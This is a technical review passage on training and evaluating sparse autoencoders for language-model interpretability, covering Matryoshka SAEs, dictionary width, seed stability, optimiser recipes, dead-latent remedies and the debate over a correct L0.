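The early latents have to reconstruct the input without the later ones, so they do best by learning general features. In the Lily example, suppose the first nested dictionary contains only the "female" latent. Its average error is 0.5 if that latent fires on every female word, and 1 if absorption makes the latent skip "Lily". Absorption still lowers the full SAE's average L0 from 1.5 to 1, but with the penalty counted once, absorption now raises the total loss whenever λ is below 1.

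The prefix lengths can stay fixed or vary from batch to batch. *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* uses ten prefixes per batch, always including the full SAE and drawing the other lengths at random. It also reorders the latents after each batch so that those contributing most to the reconstruction come first.

In a toy model where some features occur only together with a more general one, ordinary SAEs developed absorption, while Matryoshka SAEs recovered every feature. On the children's-story model, a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a latent that correlated at 0.98 with the original latent for female words. The closest match in an ordinary SAE of the same size fired only on variants of "she". Matryoshka SAEs also preserved the latents of small SAEs better overall at most sites, though not in the residual stream before the first block.

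Reusing computation between prefixes kept training time to 1.5 times that of an ordinary SAE. At the same L0, reconstruction was often as good as that of an ordinary SAE 0.4 times the size. Some of this loss is expected, because a general and a specific latent both fire where one is enough in an ordinary SAE. Weak activations also sometimes seemed harder to interpret.

Tests with known features support the trade-off. On the synthetic data of *SynthSAEBench* (2026), Matryoshka SAEs recovered the true features best, while SAEs based on matching pursuit, which selects latents one at a time, had the lowest reconstruction error. When feature strengths varied widely, however, standard L1 SAEs matched the true feature directions best. For language models, *HiPACE* (2026) reports that Matryoshka designs were strongest at moderate L0 on the benchmark suite SAEBench.

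Matryoshka SAEs still have problems. The image study found soft absorption in them too. Hedging occurs in narrow SAEs, and a short prefix is itself a narrow SAE, so Chanin and colleagues propose a modified version to address this. *SAE++* (2026), which presents a rival method for multimodal models, proves under its own assumptions that errors in early latents spread to later levels because every longer prefix reuses those latents. *Tree SAE* (2026) states that Matryoshka training reduces splitting, absorption and composition but doesn't identify which specific latents belong under which general one.

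McDougall and colleagues used Matryoshka training in Gemma Scope 2, whose residual-stream SAEs have between 16,000 and 1 million latents. This training orders the latents, so they could take a prefix from each layer's SAE to initialise models that span several layers. They still list as an open problem whether Matryoshka SAEs help to resolve feature splitting.

### New features or finer divisions

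Wider dictionaries both find new features and subdivide old ones. Leask separated the two effects by "stitching", or inserting latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some inserted latents improved the smaller SAE's performance, so they carried information it lacked. Others behaved like latents it already had and could replace them. The improvement shows that smaller SAEs are incomplete, but it does not prove that every novel latent matches a feature the model uses.

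Gao and colleagues also found signs of better coverage. They collected 61 classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language or sentiment, and recorded how well the best single latent solved each one. Wider SAEs generally did better. But the score uses only the best latent for each task, so a wider SAE has an advantage simply from having more candidates. The score also does not drop when the SAE splits other concepts.

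### Stability across random seeds

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared training runs that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared between seeds, which suggests that SAEs do not find a unique set of features. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than L1 SAEs did, even at similar sparsity.

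Borobia and colleagues found far less agreement on the residual stream, with an expansion factor of 8 and K = 64. Only 1.1–3.9% of latents had a match in another run, where a match is a pair of mutual nearest neighbors with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Limited data may explain part of the disagreement. They trained on activations from 1.5 million tokens, and 20,000 steps passed over that data roughly 27 to 55 times, depending on the batch size.

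More training data seems to improve stability. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the share of stable latents generally rose with training length for K = 64 and K = 128, reaching about 64% and 56% after 1 billion tokens. For K = 256, it stayed near zero. These studies differ in sites, data and matching rules as well as in width, so their percentages do not show how width affects stability.

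Unstable latents can still reflect reproducible structure. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared runs across several models, layers and dictionary sizes. Stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable latents had little effect individually and mostly fired on rare surface patterns in the text, but as a group they reflected low-dimensional subspaces that recurred across seeds.

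In the circle example, rotating all eight latents by the same angle leaves the average error unchanged, which suggests how different seeds can settle on different directions within the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed in a synthetic experiment that SAEs can recover a subspace reliably without recovering unique latents inside it.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that activations often differ between runs even when the decoder directions look fairly stable, so similar dictionaries can still produce different activations for a given token. Matryoshka training does not guarantee the same useful latents across runs or sparsity levels either, according to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

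### Choosing a width

The case for a wide SAE is strongest when the concept of interest is rare. A feature with strength 1 that occurs on one token in a million can lower the average squared error by at most $10^{-6}$, so the SAE will usually use its latents for more frequent features unless it has enough for both. The training data must also contain enough examples. A run of 8 billion tokens would include about 8,000 examples of this feature, while a run of 1 million would include only about one. Many latents in very wide SAEs may also stop firing during training, which reduces the usable width.

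A narrower SAE may be more convenient for general concepts, though its latents are more likely to mix correlated features. Leask recommends choosing the width to suit the task. But a circuit may use both a general feature like "female name" and a specific one like "Lily", and then no single width of ordinary SAE is ideal. Matryoshka SAEs are meant for this situation.

In a wide SAE, a silent latent is weak evidence that its concept is absent, because a more specific latent may have absorbed that example. Testing a small group of latents together, as in the first-letter experiments, gives better evidence. Scores for single latents can also mislead. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) shows that when two latents share a concept, each receives only a fraction of the score a single latent would have had. It suggests this may be why only 9.75% of latents passed one of its tests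 on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 53.82% on Gemma 2, although the language models differed too.

Descriptions of latents also need to be more precise as width grows. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The broader description "stop" still gets a high automated score, because it covers every case where the feature fires and the score gives little weight to false positives. They expect such errors to become more severe in larger SAEs, whose latents fire less often and are more specific.

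## Optimiser settings and latents that stop firing

Many latents in a wide SAE stop firing early in training and never start again. In January 2024, Anthropic reported that more than half the latents in a very large SAE could easily be dead, even with dead ones reset during training. The number of latents that keep firing depends on the learning rate, the starting weights and how quickly the sparsity penalty reaches full strength.

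### How a latent dies

Let $z_i = w_i\cdot x + b_i$ be the pre-activation of latent $i$, with encoder direction $w_i$ and bias $b_i$. With a ReLU, the gradient for the encoder direction is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial f_i}\,\mathbf{1}[z_i>0]\,x,$$

and the gradient for the bias is the same without the factor $x$. If $z_i$ is negative on every token, both are always zero. The decoder column gets no gradient either, because its gradient is proportional to $f_i$. The latent then stays silent unless something else changes its input, such as a shift in the decoder bias that some SAEs subtract before encoding.

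A full-strength penalty can make a latent stop firing before it has learned anything. Let $r$ be the residual left by the other latents, and $d$ this latent's unit-length decoder column. By the one-latent rule for an L1 penalty, a weak activation grows only if $r\cdot d$ exceeds $\lambda/2$. At the start of training, $d$ is random. If $r$ has length $\sqrt{n}$ and no preferred direction, $r\cdot d$ has a standard deviation of about 1 across tokens. With λ = 5, it exceeds the threshold of 2.5 on only 0.6% of tokens, and on the rest the gradient reduces the latent's activation.

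In February 2024, Anthropic gave a similar explanation for the cluster of very rare latents described in the first section. The latents' decoder columns were indistinguishable from random directions, which suggests that the L1 penalty had suppressed the latents before they learned useful directions. But their encoder directions were nearly identical. Subtracting the decoder bias had given the encoder's input a constant component, and the latents' weights on that component acted as an extra negative bias.

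A high learning rate increases the damage from a single unhelpful firing. Every recipe below uses Adam, an optimiser that divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. The decay rates of the two averages are β1 and β2. A parameter with a steady gradient moves by about the learning rate η at each step, whatever the gradient's size. After a long silence, though, both averages are near zero, and one new gradient $g$ moves the parameter by a total of about

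$$\eta\,\frac{g}{\sqrt{(1-\beta_2)\,g^2}} \approx 32\,\eta \quad\text{for } \beta_2=0.999.$$

With β1 = 0 this happens in one step, and with β1 = 0.9 it is spread over about ten steps. In a stream of 2,500 dimensions, with inputs of length 1 and η = 7 × 10⁻⁵, each encoder weight moves by 0.0022, which can lower the pre-activation on that token by 0.09. A random encoder direction of length 1 typically gives pre-activations of only 0.02, so the latent may no longer fire on similar tokens.

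A poor initial bias can keep some latents from firing from the first training step. Suppose the mean vector accounts for 90% of the mean squared norm and all biases start at zero. If the encoder directions are random and the rest of the activation has no preferred direction, about 6% of latents fire on fewer than one token in a million, and another 6% fire on almost every token. Starting the decoder bias near the centre of the data and subtracting it before encoding avoids both problems.

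In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Bloom (2024) started the decoder bias at the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to a sample of activations. This seemed to prevent dense latents that had made earlier runs look better than they were. The final decoder biases were closer to the median than to the mean, although starting at the mean may have worked just as well.

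### Six recipes

The table compares the main settings. A dagger marks a setting that the team reports tuning or comparing with alternatives.

| Recipe | Learning rate | β1, β2 | Batch size (tokens) | Learning-rate schedule | Penalty warm-up | Training tokens | Initialisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2024 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ † | 0.9, 0.999 | 2,048 or 4,096 | Linear decay over the last 20% | First 5% of steps | 0.4–0.8 billion by default † | Encoder is the decoder transposed, columns about 0.1 long, biases zero |
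| Anthropic, January 2025 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ † | 0.9, 0.999 | 32,768 | Linear decay over the last 20% | Whole run | Varies † | Encoder is a scaled transpose, encoder biases set from data |
| Gemma Scope (Lieberum and colleagues) | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0, 0.999 | 4,096 | Cosine warm-up over 1,000 steps | First 10,000 steps | 4–16 billion | Encoder is the decoder transposed, columns of length one, biases zero |
| Gemma Scope 2 (McDougall and colleagues) | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0, 0.999 | 4,096 | Cosine warm-up over 1,000 steps | First 50,000 steps | — | As in Gemma Scope |
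| Gao and colleagues | Varies with width † | 0.9, 0.999 † | 131,072 † | Constant † | No penalty | Up to 40 billion | Encoder parallel to decoder †, decoder bias at geometric median |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE (He and colleagues) | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0, 0.999 | 20,480 | Linear warm-up over 1,000 steps | First 2,000 steps | About 9 billion | — |

Anthropic did not ablate every choice in either recipe. In 2024, it looked for changes that consistently lowered the loss by at least 1%, or that simplified training at about the same loss. This rule can retain settings that no longer help. In March 2024, Anthropic reported that several earlier recommendations, including ghost gradients (described below) and a change to β1, had stopped making a meaningful difference after other changes and bug fixes. Gao and colleagues also found no major benefit from tuning the two decay rates.

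#### Learning rate

Gao and colleagues found that the largest learning rate at which training converges falls as $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of latents, so an SAE with four times as many latents needs about half the rate. The best rate for training to convergence was about a quarter of the best rate for a fixed compute budget. Across the layers and sites of GPT-2 small, the best rate varied by less than a factor of two, so using one rate for every layer of that model should do little harm.

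Learning-rate warm-up keeps the early steps small, while the decoder columns still point in random directions. *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* started at a tenth of the normal learning rate, increased it to the full rate over 1,000 steps, and repeated this after each reset of dead latents. This noticeably improved the loss recovered at a width of 131,000. Bloom found that warm-up kept latents from dying early, but did not test it separately after adding ghost gradients.

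Gao and colleagues tried several learning-rate decay schedules and found no consistent reduction in the tokens needed to converge. They also noticed, without testing it formally, that decay reduced the number of dead latents in runs trained on a limited budget.

#### Penalty warm-up

Raising λ gradually lets the columns turn towards useful directions before the penalty becomes strong. Anthropic's 2024 recipe, Gemma Scope and the Qwen suite all warm up over about 41 million tokens (with batches of 4,096 in Anthropic's case), despite very different step counts. McDougall and colleagues use five times as many tokens.

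In Anthropic's 2025 recipe, λ reaches its final value only at the last step, so a checkpoint from halfway through has trained under at most half the intended penalty. Over the last fifth of training, λ rises from 80% to 100% of its final value while the learning rate falls to zero. The latents may therefore not fully adjust to the final penalty, and L0 may end slightly higher than it would after longer training at the final λ.

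#### Batch size and stability

Anthropic chose batch sizes that it believed were below the critical size, beyond which larger batches bring diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues used much larger batches to spread the work over many processors. With suitable settings, batch size had little effect on the error at convergence but a substantial effect on runs with a fixed compute budget.

OpenAI needed gradient clipping, which caps the length of the overall gradient, to keep its GPT-4 SAEs from diverging at high learning rates. Anthropic also clips gradients, but suspects that a better initialisation might make this unnecessary.

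### Input scale under Adam

Multiplying every input by $c$ multiplies the best biases and thresholds by $c$, as shown earlier. The gradients also grow, by about $c^2$ for the weights and $c$ for the biases, but Adam divides this growth out, so each step is still at most about the learning rate $\eta$. A bias that had to move a distance $D$ at the old scale must now move $cD$, which takes at least about $cD/\eta$ steps instead of $D/\eta$.

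Suppose again that the mean vector accounts for 90% of the mean squared norm and the decoder bias starts at zero. If the inputs have a norm of $\sqrt{n}$, a typical entry of the mean is 0.95. At Anthropic's 2024 learning rate, the bias needs about 19,000 steps to reach it, nearly a tenth of the default run. If the inputs have a norm of 1 in 2,500 dimensions, a typical entry is 0.019, and the bias needs about 270 steps at Gemma Scope's learning rate. Until the bias reaches the mean, the latents have to reconstruct it. Raising the learning rate would speed up the bias, but the weights would also take larger steps, which could make latents stop firing.

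Small inputs cause the opposite problem. A step of 7 × 10⁻⁵ changes a threshold of 0.032 by 0.2%, but if the inputs and the threshold were 100 times smaller, the same step would change it by 22%. Anthropic's 2025 recipe avoids this by learning the logarithm of each threshold, so that a given step changes the threshold by the same percentage at any scale.

The decoder bias's learning rate may not need careful tuning. Gao and colleagues note that it should in theory grow with the input norm, but they found that a very wide range of values worked. They start the bias at the geometric median, so it doesn't have to move far, and the result may not apply to SAEs whose biases start at zero.

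The effects of two other optimiser settings, the clipping threshold and Adam's ε, depend on gradient scale. Clipping at a fixed norm affects more steps when gradients are larger. Adam adds the constant ε to its denominator, so its steps shrink when gradients are small enough to approach ε. Gao and colleagues encountered this because they averaged gradients over large batches, and they lowered ε to 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰.

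JumpReLU's bandwidth, the gradient window described earlier, must grow with the inputs too. In sweeps over several layers and sites, Lieberum and colleagues found that a window wider than their 0.001 gave good sparsity but worse reconstruction. A narrower window made the gradient estimates so noisy that the thresholds failed to train and the SAE did not become sparse. If the inputs were ten times larger and the window stayed the same, it would contain about a tenth as many pre-activations, so a width that had worked could become too narrow to train the thresholds.

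### Reviving dead latents

#### Resampling

Bricken and colleagues reset dead latents at fixed points during training:

1. Find the latents that have not fired for many thousands of steps.
2. Measure the SAE's loss on a large sample of inputs, and draw one input for each dead latent, with probability proportional to the squared loss.
3. Point the latent's encoder and decoder directions at that input, and make the encoder vector short so that the latent fires weakly at first.
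4. Set its encoder bias to zero and clear Adam's running averages for its parameters.

In *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, each round of resampling raised loss recovered considerably, while L0 jumped and then settled only slightly above its old value. The new direction given to the latents matters, since resetting them to ordinary random weights worked much worse. The main drawback of resampling is that both terms of the loss spike after each round and need time to settle. With three rounds, Bloom needed 1 billion tokens and about 20 hours to train an SAE with 50,000 latents on GPT-2 small.

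#### Ghost gradients

Anthropic's January 2024 method gives dead latents a gradient at every step:

1. Compute the normal reconstruction and the residual it leaves.
2. Take the latents that have not fired for 2 million tokens, and run them alone through the SAE with an exponential in place of the ReLU.
3. Scale their combined output to half the length of the residual.
4. Compute the squared error between the residual and this output.
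5. Rescale that error to the size of the normal reconstruction error and add it to the loss.

The exponential and its slope are positive everywhere, so a dead latent receives a gradient even when its pre-activation is far below zero. Its output has a smaller norm than the residual it is trained to match, so training tends to raise the pre-activation until the latent fires again. The method roughly doubled the compute. Anthropic found few dead latents afterwards, often none, and the results were at least as good as with resampling for the same number of live latents.

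In February 2024, Anthropic disclosed a bug that had marked every latent as dead for the first steps of training. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse, so some of the benefit of ghost gradients may have come from applying them to all latents early on. In initial experiments on larger models, ghost gradients made little difference.

The GPT-2 small suite had a different error in its code, which computed $\exp(\mathrm{ReLU}(z))$ instead of $\exp(z)$. For a dead latent, $z$ is negative, so the ReLU returns zero and the exponential is always 1. Every dead latent therefore contributed with the same strength, and its encoder received no gradient. The extra loss could turn the decoder column towards the residual but could not directly make the latent fire.

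Bloom initially credited ghost gradients with the low number of dead latents. After further tests, Bloom attributed much of the improvement to halving the width to about 25,000 latents. The tests also showed that a correct implementation of ghost gradients reduced dead latents further.

#### TopK's auxiliary loss

The auxiliary loss that Gao and colleagues added to TopK, called AuxK, is simpler. It flags latents that have been silent for 10 million tokens. On each token, it takes the 512 flagged latents with the highest pre-activations and uses them to reconstruct the main SAE's error $e = x-\hat{x}$. If their reconstruction is $\hat{e}$, the total loss is

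$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\lVert e-\hat{e}\rVert_2^2.$$

The selected latents are trained to reconstruct the error left by the live ones, which gives them a chance of entering the top K. The encoder has already computed their pre-activations, so AuxK adds only about 10% to the compute. Training was not very sensitive to the auxiliary loss weight, set at 1/32, or to the number of dead latents selected.

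### Starting latents in a usable state

#### Tied initialisation

Most of the recipes use tied initialisation, which starts each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder column and then lets the two diverge. If $r$ is the part of the input that the other latents leave unreconstructed and $d$ is the latent's unit-length decoder column, firing with strength $f$ changes the squared error by $f^2 - 2f\,(r\cdot d)$. At the start of training, $r$ is still the whole input, so a unit-length encoder direction that matches $d$ gives $r\cdot d = f$, and firing lowers the error by $f^2$. If the directions are unrelated, $r\cdot d$ is zero on average and firing raises the error by $f^2$, so training pushes untied latents to fire less. Gao and colleagues found that tied initialisation substantially reduced the error and, together with AuxK, accounted for most of their reduction in dead latents.

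With many latents, the decoder columns must also start short. If they have length $s$ and point in random directions, a ReLU SAE with zero biases and a tied encoder initially outputs about $s^2 m/(2n)$ times its input. With 32 latents per dimension and columns of length one, the output is 16 times too long, and the gradient reduces the activation of every latent that fires. Columns of length 0.1 reduce the factor to 0.16, but the factor still grows with width. This fits Anthropic's April 2024 observation that the initial error increases with $m$. TopK limits the problem because only K latents contribute, and Gao and colleagues found no benefit from matching the length of the initial output to that of the input.

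#### Biases set from data

Anthropic's 2025 recipe passes a subset of the data through the untrained encoder and sets each encoder bias so that its latent fires on a fraction $10{,}000/m$ of inputs, where $m$ is the number of latents. About 10,000 latents therefore fire per input at the start, whatever the width. In an SAE with 1 million latents, each latent initially fires on 1% of inputs. With zero biases and a plain ReLU, each would fire on about half of inputs, while biases that were too negative would silence some latents completely. Anthropic thinks this step is important for avoiding dead latents but gives no comparison without it.

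#### A small loss on silent latents

The same recipe adds a "pre-act loss" that pulls silent latents towards their thresholds:

$$\lambda_P\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(\theta_i - z_i)\,\lVert d_i\rVert_2, \qquad \lambda_P=3\times10^{-6}.$$

Anthropic's printed formula uses the activation $f_i$ where the formula here uses the pre-activation $z_i$. Anthropic probably meant the pre-activation, as the name suggests, because $f_i$ is zero for a silent latent and would give its encoder almost no gradient.

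The coefficient is tiny because the loss acts on every token where a latent does not fire. For a latent with a column of length one that fires once in 100,000 tokens, the gradient from this loss adds up to 0.3 between firings. A dead latent gets no other gradient, and Adam rescales this one to nearly a full step as long as it stays well above ε. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, the encoder bias could rise by 1 in about 5,000 steps. Anthropic describes the loss as extremely helpful but reports no dead-latent rate.

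### Reported dead-latent rates

| SAE | Remedies | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|
| Very large L1 SAEs, Anthropic | Resampling | Over 50% in some cases |
| GPT-2 small, 2 million latents, Gao and colleagues | None | Up to 90% |
| GPT-4, 16 million latents, Gao and colleagues | AuxK and tied initialisation | 7% |
| L1 SAEs, Anthropic, April 2024 | Tied initialisation and penalty warm-up | Under 1% |
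| GPT-2 small, layers 0–3, Bloom | Faulty ghost gradients and learning-rate warm-up | 14–20% |
| GPT-2 small, layers 6–11, Bloom | Faulty ghost gradients and learning-rate warm-up | 0% |

The rows differ in width, model and penalty, so they can't be used to rank the remedies. Resampling, for example, can work well at moderate scale. Gao and colleagues resampled their L1 baselines on GPT-2 small four times, and the baselines had no more dead latents than the TopK SAEs.

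The GPT-2 suite gives the cleanest comparison between layers because every layer had the same width and λ. Its dead latents were concentrated in the early layers. Residual-stream vectors are shorter there, so the same λ is in effect a stronger penalty. Early layers may also have fewer features for the latents to learn.

### Shuffling, context length and amount of data

Tokens from one passage tend to have related activations, so most teams shuffle activations before training. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled them in groups of about a million and guessed that a perfect shuffle would add little, but did not check this systematically. Bloom kept a buffer of about 500,000 tokens and refilled and reshuffled it whenever training had used half of it.

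The only direct comparison found no benefit from shuffling. In *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, three runs without shuffling had some of the best trade-offs between L0 and loss recovered. The comparison was informal, the runs were short, and the dataset already came in random document order. The passages were only 128 tokens long, so an unshuffled batch of 4,096 contained tokens from 32 passages. With passages of 1,024 tokens, it would contain tokens from only four, and shuffling might matter more.

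Context length affects which activations the SAE is trained on. Gao and colleagues used passages of 64 tokens and found that later positions were harder to reconstruct, perhaps because they contain more features. Training only on short passages leaves out later positions. It also increases the share of first tokens, from 0.1% of the data at a length of 1,024 to 1.6% at a length of 64. The vectors of first tokens can be more than ten times as long as the others.

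There is stronger evidence that the amount of training data matters. In Gao and colleagues' 16-million-latent SAE, the latents that best matched known concepts began to develop only after about 10 billion tokens. In GPT-2 small, SAEs on earlier layers needed noticeably more tokens to converge, so the same number of tokens does not train every layer equally well.

### What these settings cost the interpreter

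At layer 0 of the GPT-2 suite, 20% of the 24,576 latents were dead, leaving about 19,700 usable, while all were alive from layer 6 onwards. Comparing layer 0 with these later layers therefore also means comparing different effective widths.

Bloom found it difficult to prevent both dead and dense latents, because a lower sparsity penalty left fewer latents dead but made others more likely to fire on more than 1% of tokens. These dense latents greatly improved reconstruction but seemed mostly uninterpretable. Average L0 and prediction loss can therefore look good even when a few dense latents account for much of the reconstruction. Bloom treated the histogram of firing frequencies as one of the most important checks when tuning.

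Some dense latents may come from the optimiser. Among the ten densest latents, Gao and colleagues often found pairs pointing in opposite directions, and the latent that fired less often in each pair always seemed uninterpretable. They conjecture that it cancels unwanted activations of the other, and they regard this as an optimisation failure. If such pairs instead represent the positive and negative values of one quantity, as discussed earlier, they would be a property of the language model.

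Undertraining can distort L0 directly. In *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, runs with lower learning rates seemed to settle at a higher L0 without recovering more loss, although they too had stopped early. If slow training generally leaves extra latents active, training every layer on the same number of tokens would inflate L0 in the early layers, which converge more slowly, and hide part of any rise towards the middle of the network. A larger share of dead latents in the early layers could have the opposite effect. Measuring L0 and the number of live latents at two or more training lengths for each layer would show how much these effects contribute.

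## How many latents should be active

Researchers disagree on whether L0 has a correct value. Many papers treat it as a point on the tradeoff curve between sparsity and fidelity, and compare SAEs by their whole curves. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that a given set of activations has a correct L0, and that an SAE trained at a different value learns latents that mix features.

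### The two positions

The trade-off view has three premises:

1. More active latents lower the error, and no point on the curve stands out. The smooth curves that Cunningham and colleagues found support this.
2. At a given L0, a lower error means a better dictionary.
3. Different tasks call for different amounts of sparsity. Someone who reads latents one by one wants few of them, while someone who splices reconstructions into a running model needs a low error.

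On this view, L0 is a free choice, and the better SAE is the one with the lower curve.

The correct-L0 view has four premises:

1. An activation is a sum of feature directions, and each feature is either present or absent on a given token.
2. The average number of features present, called the true L0, is therefore a fact about the activations.
3. An SAE should recover the feature directions, and a low error matters only as a means to that end.
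4. Training finds those directions only if the SAE's L0 matches the true L0.

The sharpest conflict is over how to interpret reconstruction error. If training at the wrong L0 favors latents that mix features, lower error at that L0 can indicate a worse dictionary.

### Two features and one active latent

Suppose features A and B have perpendicular directions, and each has strength 1 when present. They occur together on 40% of tokens, A alone on 20%, B alone on 20% and neither on 20%, so the true L0 is 1.2. The SAE has two latents with no biases and matching encoder and decoder directions, but only one latent may fire on each token. The table compares a correct dictionary with one whose first latent is a mixture of A and B.

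| Features present | Share of tokens | Error with latents (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Error with latents (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 20% | 0 | 0.36 |
| B only | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 40% | 1 | 0.04 |
| Neither | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.40 | 0.088 |

The mixed dictionary reduces the average error by more than three quarters, because the correct one can reconstruct only one feature on tokens that have both. If both latents may fire, the correct dictionary reconstructs every token perfectly. The mixed one then does worse, because reconstructing A alone would require a negative activation for the second latent.

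Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove more generally that, for TopK SAEs of this simple kind, if some tokens have more than K features present, tilting a latent slightly toward an omitted feature lowers the average error. Training would therefore move away from the correct dictionary even if it started there.

An L0 that is too high causes a different problem. Suppose both latents fire on every token that contains A or B, which raises the average L0 to 1.6. Latents along (1, −0.2) and (−0.2, 1) then reconstruct every token perfectly. For example, A alone is 1.04 times the first plus 0.21 times the second. The correct dictionary also reconstructs every token perfectly, so minimizing reconstruction error does not favor it.

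### Toy models with known features

The smaller toy model in *Sparse but Wrong* has five features, each present on 40% of samples, so its true L0 is 2. One feature is positively correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five directions. Another SAE, with an L0 of 1.8, started from the correct dictionary, but training added a positive component of the correlated feature to each of the other four latents. The added component was negative when the correlation was negative, and there was no mixing when the features were uncorrelated.

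The proof does not fully explain why the sign of the mixing followed the sign of the correlation. Without biases, a latent benefits from a positive component of any omitted feature that occurs alongside it, whether or not the two are correlated. A decoder bias could explain the pattern by supplying the average amount of the omitted feature, so that the mixing would depend only on the feature's covariance with the latent.

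Negative correlations may be the more serious problem for language, because most topics rarely appear together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component of "Harry Potter". Steering with this latent would also push against the unrelated "Harry Potter" feature, and the opposite of a feature direction may not represent anything in the model.

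Their larger model has 50 features in 100 dimensions and a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features, and the latents for frequent features were affected most. At 18, some latents were mixed, but many were still correct. The SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features and limited to the same L0, so a standard plot of error against L0 would make the wrong dictionary look better.

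Whether L0 rises or falls to its final value during training also matters. An SAE that started at an L0 of 20 and gradually moved down to 11 learned the correct features, but one that started at 2 and moved up to 11 still had many incorrect latents at the end. This supports warming up the penalty, since training then usually starts at a high L0.

### A proxy computed from the decoder

The true features of a language model are unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs of mixing in the SAE's weights. If many latents contain a component of the same feature, their decoder directions overlap more. The proxy is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder columns:

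$$c_{\mathrm{dec}} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|,$$

where $m$ is the number of latents. In the two-feature example, $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is 0 for the correct dictionary and 0.6 for the mixed one.

In the 50-feature model, $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still roughly lowest there when the features overlapped because they shared 40 dimensions. With only 25 latents, the minimum moved to an L0 of about 7.6, the average number of the 25 most frequent features present at once. The correct L0 therefore depends on the SAE's width as well as on the activations, and it should be lower for a narrower SAE. Some mixing remained even at 7.6 because of the hedging that occurs in narrow SAEs.

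JumpReLU SAEs behaved similarly in the toy model. Their L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of penalty coefficients λ. If SAEs trained on real models did the same, a plateau in L0 as λ varied would be another sign of the correct L0.

In a real model, the proxy must distinguish mixing from background overlap. Random directions in the 2,304-dimensional residual stream of Gemma 2 2B have an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.017. Adding the same feature to every latent with a weight of 0.1 would raise that average only to about 0.018. Mixing confined to a few latents would barely change it, and features with similar directions would raise it even without mixing.

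### Tests on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 32,768 latents at many L0 values and compared $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ with results on over 100 sparse probing tasks. For each task, they trained classifiers on a few latents, as in the first-letter tests. On the language model curves, they mainly looked for the "elbow", the point just above the range of L0 values in which $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ rises sharply.

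| Model and layer | SAE | Decoder similarity | Best sparse probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 5 | BatchTopK | Elbow near 200, minimum on a long flat stretch | Near 200 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, layer 7 | BatchTopK | Clear minimum, elbow near 200 | Near 200 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | BatchTopK | Minimum near 200 | Near the elbow |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | JumpReLU | Minimum at about 250–300 | Near the elbow |

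They put the correct L0 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B at around 200–250. They also plotted results for layer 20 but did not state a correct L0 for it.

The agreement is encouraging but imprecise. In the toy models, the minimum of $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ marked the true L0, but in layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B the elbow matched the probing results better. No formula locates the elbow, and a reader who has seen the probing results might place it to fit them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say the metric is better at ruling out clearly wrong values, especially low ones, than at finding an exact optimum. They recommend using it alongside probing when labelled data are available.

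A single L0 may also not suit every latent. At layer 12, they measured how strongly the activations project onto each decoder direction. At an L0 of 750, most projections were closer to zero than at an L0 of 200, but a separate group had become very large. They suspect that some latents were firing too often and others still too rarely. JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent, which may be why its probing performance declined less at high L0 than BatchTopK's.

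### Whether a true L0 exists

The number of features present varies from token to token even in the toy models, so the true L0 is only an average. If five independent features each occur on 40% of tokens, 32% of tokens have more than two of them. A TopK SAE with K = 2 has too few active latents on those tokens, even though K equals the true average, so the proof's condition for mixing still holds. BatchTopK and JumpReLU let the count vary, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used only these two in their language-model tests. They expect the results to apply to TopK too.

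The number of active features is harder to define when features form a hierarchy. In the "Lily" example from the discussion of absorption, the word's activation was (1, 1). It contains two features if "female" and "Lily" have separate directions, but only one if the whole vector counts as the feature for "Lily". If later layers use gender separately from the name, that would be a reason to count two, but the activations alone cannot show whether they do.

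*SynthSAEBench*, by the same two researchers, avoids the problem by specifying the hierarchy in advance. Its synthetic data have 16,384 features, some of them arranged in trees, where a child feature can occur only when its parent is present. Parent and child both count toward the true L0 of 34. A real language model has no such specification. Even without hierarchies, a feature whose strength varies continuously down to zero has no natural threshold for being "present".

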